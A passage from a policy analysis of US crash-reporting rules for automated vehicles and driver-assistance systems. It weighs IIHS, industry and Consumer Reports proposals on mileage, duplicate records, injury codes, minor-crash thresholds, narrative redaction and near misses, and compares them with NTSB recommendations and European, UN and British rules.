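The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects mainly to the work of deciding what to report. A carmaker has to check every crash it hears about, and keep checking if the first account is unclear. According to the Alliance, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under the older early-warning rules. That is nearly five times the number of Level 2 crash reports NHTSA now expects each year. Many of those claims had nothing to do with driver assistance, but the share that might involve it is growing. More than a quarter of 2021 models had Level 2 features, and roughly half of new vehicles offered them by 2025.

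The Alliance also says that NHTSA has never tried to show that the safety benefit justifies the burden. That criticism is fair, although the Avride recall and the investigations that used Level 2 reports are some evidence of a benefit. The Alliance would accept a national database that helped NHTSA develop rules for ADS vehicles, but only if states and cities could no longer require their own reports.

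### Mileage by place and month

IIHS wants every company to report its fleet's mileage each month, by location. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for operators other than Waymo.

A robotaxi company could easily supply mileage figures, since its cars log their trips and California already collects some of this data. Carmakers would find it harder, because calculating a crash rate for Level 2 driver assistance requires knowing how far customers drove with the system switched on, and many cars don't send that information.

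The NTSB asked for this in 2017, when it recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the automation enabled. In letters of April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) closed that recommendation, classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and issued new recommendations. These don't mention mileage, so the board is no longer pressing for it.

NHTSA objects to requiring mileage reports because it runs the order to find defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates one. Mileage totals alone could also mislead. An operator that drives downtown at night would look worse than one that drives in quiet suburbs at noon, even if its software were better. The Alliance makes a similar complaint, that the crash data do not account for the number of vehicles or miles. Mileage reporting would fix part of that problem, but the Alliance does not include it in its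 recommended changes.

For a fair comparison, NHTSA would need to separate driverless miles from those with a test driver, in addition to breaking mileage down by location and month. Ideally, it would also separate freeway miles from street miles and occupied cars from empty ones. Even then, one month of data would be weak evidence of a small fleet's safety. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a month in one city would average 0.4 police-reportable crashes a month. A fleet with twice that crash rate would still have no such crash in about 44% of months.

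### One record per crash

To deal with duplicates, IIHS suggests that NHTSA either mark one record of each crash as primary or merge the reports into a single record with the latest information in every field. IIHS prefers the merged record. Of the 3,773 filings Jang started with, 800 were superseded versions or further reports of a crash already in the file, and each research team now has to remove them itself.

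The work would fall mainly on NHTSA, whose staff would have to choose between conflicting accounts. The best argument against merging reports is that old versions are evidence. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first report and its ten-day update, and a file containing only the corrected record would hide that. Marking one record as primary and keeping the others seems better, because researchers could count each crash once and still see the earlier versions.

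### Codes instead of prose

IIHS wants companies to report injuries on KABCO, the scale police use, which runs from K (killed) through A (suspected serious injury), B (suspected minor injury) and C (possible injury) to O (no apparent injury). It also wants them to code the type of damage, such as a scratched bumper, a dented panel or a broken sensor, and to classify crashes by the types that FARS and CRSS use.

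Two smaller requested changes would remove problems that Jang had to work around. One would add a field for the level of automation in use immediately before impact, to identify crashes where a human had already taken over. The other would clearly distinguish remote operation, in which a person drives the car from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which the person only advises it.

IIHS and the Alliance have both noticed that a light knock can exceed the $1,000 threshold by breaking an expensive sensor. A damage code for "damaged sensor, no other damage" would let researchers set such crashes aside.

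Under the injury proposal, an A rating from a company might not mean the same as one from a police officer, because officers apply KABCO at the scene, whereas a company may learn of an injury from a phone call or a lawyer's letter. A new scale would also create another break in the data soon after the one in June 2025, and NHTSA's current "moderate" level has no exact equivalent in KABCO. The agency could collect ratings on both scales for a year or two so that researchers could see how they correspond.

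Operators would still code their own crashes, but they would have less room to slant the facts when choosing "front of vehicle 1 to rear of vehicle 2" from a list than when writing a paragraph.

### Should minor crashes drop out of the file?

IIHS and the Alliance both want companies to file fewer full reports on minor crashes. IIHS points out that matching the criteria to what human drivers report to the police would greatly reduce the number of reports and make comparisons easier. The Alliance wants NHTSA to exclude minor property damage from the definition of a crash and to drop the remaining duty to report ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage.

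A police-style threshold would cut costs and improve the statistics, but it would make the file less useful as an early warning. The 16 Avride crashes that led to an investigation and a recall included only one alleged minor injury, and many of them might never have been reported under such a threshold.

Suppose a software fault causes one crash a week, and investigators notice the pattern after five reports. That would take about five weeks if companies reported every crash, but about 23 weeks if only 22% of the crashes qualified, which is the share that IIHS judged reportable. A growing fleet could have many more crashes during the extra weeks, and a later one might be serious.

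A police-style threshold would also remove some of the most useful minor crashes. A $300 scrape against a parked car may show that the software misjudged a gap, but few people would call the police about it. The 2025 threshold mostly removes crashes in which someone else hit the ADS vehicle, so it hinders the search for defects less than the change the Alliance wants.

As a compromise, IIHS suggests that companies could report less severe crashes through a "streamlined" procedure if NHTSA needs those reports for defect investigations. IIHS doesn't specify the contents, but a useful form would need at least the time and place, the software version, whether the ADS was on at impact, each vehicle's speed and movement, the points of contact, and a one-sentence description. NHTSA could then ask for video of any crashes that looked similar, as it did with Avride.

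A short form would need a rule for which crashes qualify. The "reasonable person" test would be a poor one, because even the IIHS researchers put 79 of the 159 crashes they counted in the "maybe" group. Companies would also have a motive to choose the form that makes a crash look minor. NHTSA could instead require the full form for crashes on the five-day track and the short form for those on the monthly track. IIHS notes that the five-day criteria are closer to police practice, and asks for a field showing which set of criteria each crash met. The five-day criteria still don't match police practice exactly, since a crash goes on that track if a fleet tows its own car for a misaligned sensor.

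A short form would save a modest amount of time. NHTSA expects about 9,100 reports and 19,208 hours of paperwork a year, or roughly two hours per report. If the form halved the time for the 2,615 monthly ADS reports included in that annual total, it would save about 2,750 hours, or 14%. The real saving is probably smaller, because reports on minor crashes presumably already take less time than average. Carmakers would save almost no time on Level 2 systems, for which they file no monthly reports.

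Even so, the short form is the most promising way to resolve the conflict. Researchers could easily filter out the minor crashes, while investigators could still see them. If the form were quick enough to fill out, NHTSA could also use it to resume collecting reports of the minor collisions that companies stopped reporting in June 2025.

### Fewer blank narratives

IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from withholding entire narratives and to give clear guidance on smaller redactions. Consumer Reports would protect genuine trade secrets but apply a "heavy presumption of transparency" to the details of a crash on a public road. The change would matter most for Level 2 reports, because Tesla files most of them and withholds nearly all of its narratives.

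NHTSA's lawyers would have more work, because they would have to judge individual phrases instead of accepting a blank field. They might also lose in court. The judge who let NHTSA withhold Tesla's narratives in March relied partly on the agency's habit of granting confidentiality requests. NHTSA could end that habit by announcing that it will refuse future requests, but a company could still argue that it customarily keeps the information private.

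Companies might also write less in their crash narratives if they knew rivals and injury lawyers would read them. Waymo's experience suggests that an operator can tolerate publication. But public narratives already omit injuries and air-bag deployments that appear elsewhere on the form, so NHTSA would need to require minimum contents as well as limit redaction.

### Cars that report their own crashes

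Two of the three new recommendations that the NTSB made to NHTSA after the fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes concern crash data. The first would require new cars with Level 2 driver assistance to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's criteria. The second would require these cars' event data recorders to store whether the assistance was available, whether it was on or had not switched on when the driver tried to activate it, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

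NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have an event data recorder that complies with federal rules, but those rules require only three kinds of data from before the crash: speed, throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on. A December 2024 rule increases the recording from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, according to FR Tracker's *Event Data Recorders*, but it still doesn't require a record of who or what was driving. In its *Response NHTSA NPRM Event Data Recorders*, the NTSB told NHTSA that a longer recording would not be enough to fully understand Level 2 crashes.

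Even the longer recording is not yet required. The Alliance petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did a committee of SAE International and the US arm of the carmaker Stellantis. In May 2026 the agency gave manufacturers a phased schedule from September 2028 to 2031, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* (2026). A requirement to record driver assistance would probably take at least as long.

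The NTSB asked for a response within 90 days, by mid-July, but NHTSA does not appear to have published one. In late June, the list of open NTSB recommendations on NHTSA's website did not include the new ones and still included the 2017 request for crash and mileage reports, which the board had closed in April.

Consumer Reports proposes a change that could take effect sooner. It wants NHTSA to say that a manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance must identify and report their crashes rather than wait to be notified. Ford, for example, would have had to search for crashes in the data it was already collecting to evaluate BlueCruise.

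By itself, this rule could give companies a reason to build cars that send less data. The NTSB's proposal would avoid that problem by making the data link compulsory, but it covers only new cars. The two would work better together, because the rule would apply to connected cars already on the road and the proposal to cars not yet built. Both raise privacy questions, since a crash alert reveals where a person was driving, and neither would record a scrape too light for the car's sensors to detect.

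The Alliance wants to end Level 2 reporting. It argues that NHTSA would still have owners' complaints and the early-warning reports. Those sources are weak substitutes, because an owner may not know that the automation played a part, and the early-warning rules do not require reports to identify which cars had automation. The Alliance also considers the definition of notice too broad, while Consumer Reports considers it too narrow.

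If reporting continues, the Alliance wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, to match a rule in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance in Europe and elsewhere. A shorter window would exclude some crashes in which the driver had been in control for some time before impact, but it would also make crashes with patchy data easier to miss. Ford's last record of hands-free driving in the Philadelphia crash came 23 seconds before impact, which satisfies the 30-second test but not a five-second one. IIHS wants a field showing what was in control just before impact, which would let researchers exclude irrelevant crashes without removing them from the database.

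### Why companies keep safety data to themselves

Interviews with industry insiders help explain the resistance to disclosure. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organizations by video for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked for traditional vehicle manufacturers or suppliers and half for specialists in automated driving, including one university professor. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the codes into themes.

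Some obstacles emphasized in earlier studies turned out to be manageable. Companies already blur faces to protect privacy, and they can shrink huge recordings to a workable size. The interviewees also agreed that sharing data would be useful. One thought it "crazy" how many automated cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

They were more worried about what the data would reveal. A set of dangerous events can show how a company defines danger, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its cars fail, and who might be liable. Such a set is also expensive to produce, because someone has to find the few important moments in a large amount of ordinary driving. One company had 600 to 700 people labeling data.

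Every company would benefit from seeing the others' failures, but the first to disclose its own may get nothing in return. A legal requirement to share could help because it would apply to all companies at once.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the incentives. Companies could share descriptions of dangerous scenarios without the sensor data, or contribute them to a common simulator used to test everyone's software. Universities could act as intermediaries, which some interviewees found more acceptable than giving data to competitors. Governments could help pay for preparing the data and write tiered rules that separate essential safety knowledge from commercial design. One interviewee favored federated learning, in which companies train a shared model on their own data and pass on only the improved model.

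The study did not test any of these ideas. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, which may have favored people who were unusually willing to talk, and the sample reflects a Western viewpoint. Twelve people are also too few to show how common an opinion is in the industry. Still, the interviewees' worries are useful for checking the reporting proposals. Monthly mileage and an injury code reveal almost nothing about how software works, but a narrative can reveal where it fails, and a detailed file of near misses could reveal all four things that companies want to protect.

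### Near misses and the example of aviation

Near-miss reports could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but NHTSA rejected collecting them as too burdensome. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week had one near miss per 1,000 miles, it would have 4,000 to report each week, while NHTSA expects only about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year from the whole industry. Companies would probably have to submit totals, with details of only the worst cases.

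Totals would mean little unless every company counted the same events. A company whose software flagged every hard stop would seem more dangerous than one that flagged only stops within a foot of a pedestrian. Companies would also have a reason to prefer the narrower definition once regulators began comparing totals.

Aviation has addressed fear of disclosure by promising confidentiality. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before it releases anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

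Sandhaus and colleagues argue that competitors can learn from one another, citing aviation's non-punitive reporting, standard formats, clear governance and routine monitoring of flight data. But NASA's reporting system depends on individuals who want protection from punishment, and a driverless car has no pilot to file a report. Test drivers, remote assistants and engineers could partly fill that role. For example, the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals might have explained what was on the screen.

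Voluntary reports can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. They are more useful for showing that a type of failure exists. Confidentiality also conflicts with making crash narratives public, so NHTSA would need two separate systems, with public reports for crashes and confidential ones for near misses.

### European, UN and British rules

European law already covers safety events short of a crash. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to fully automated vehicles, defines a "non-critical occurrence" to include emergency maneuvers to avoid a collision and interactions with a remote operator. Each year, manufacturers must send the authority that approved the vehicle a report on listed occurrences, with evidence of how the ADS has performed. They have a month to report certain problems they need to fix.

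They must notify the authorities of critical occurrences "without delay". These are collisions with the ADS engaged that cause an injury that needs medical assistance, deploy an air bag, or cause damage above a threshold. The definition lacks the 30-second window in NHTSA's order, so a crash just after a human took over might not count. The reports go to regulators, and the provisions do not create a public crash file like NHTSA's.

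The EU rules have had little chance to produce data. The EU has limited approvals to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. On March 24, 2026, an amendment removed the limit only for cars that park themselves in designated facilities, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains.

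GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026) reports that in June 2026, committees of the United Nations forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules adopted a regulation on ADS vehicles for countries that approve vehicles before sale. They also established a parallel global technical regulation. The new rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously after deployment and report on it, which UN News (2026) describes as a way to assess how the vehicles do in the real world.

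The first of these, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It will not bind the United States, which does not belong to the agreement behind it. But the United States belongs to the agreement behind the global technical regulation, and its representative said in January that the country would publish that draft for public comment (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

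Guidance about templates and thresholds will partly determine how comparable the UN reports are. In April the European Commission proposed a clarification for buses and all but the lightest trucks, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). It would let manufacturers choose their own change-in-velocity threshold for a critical occurrence, but would not require them to set one. If two truck makers chose different thresholds, their totals would not be comparable. The UN working group can still revise the rules, but it expects final drafts of its next amendments only by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

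Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require companies to collect and share safety information, and makes it a crime in some circumstances to withhold that information or give false information. It also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government must monitor how well authorized vehicles perform and publish a report every year. These vehicles must be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in police crash data.

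The Act would require the government to assess the whole fleet, whereas in the United States that work falls largely to IIHS, academics and the companies themselves. But much of the detail, including which data companies must supply, depends on secondary regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.
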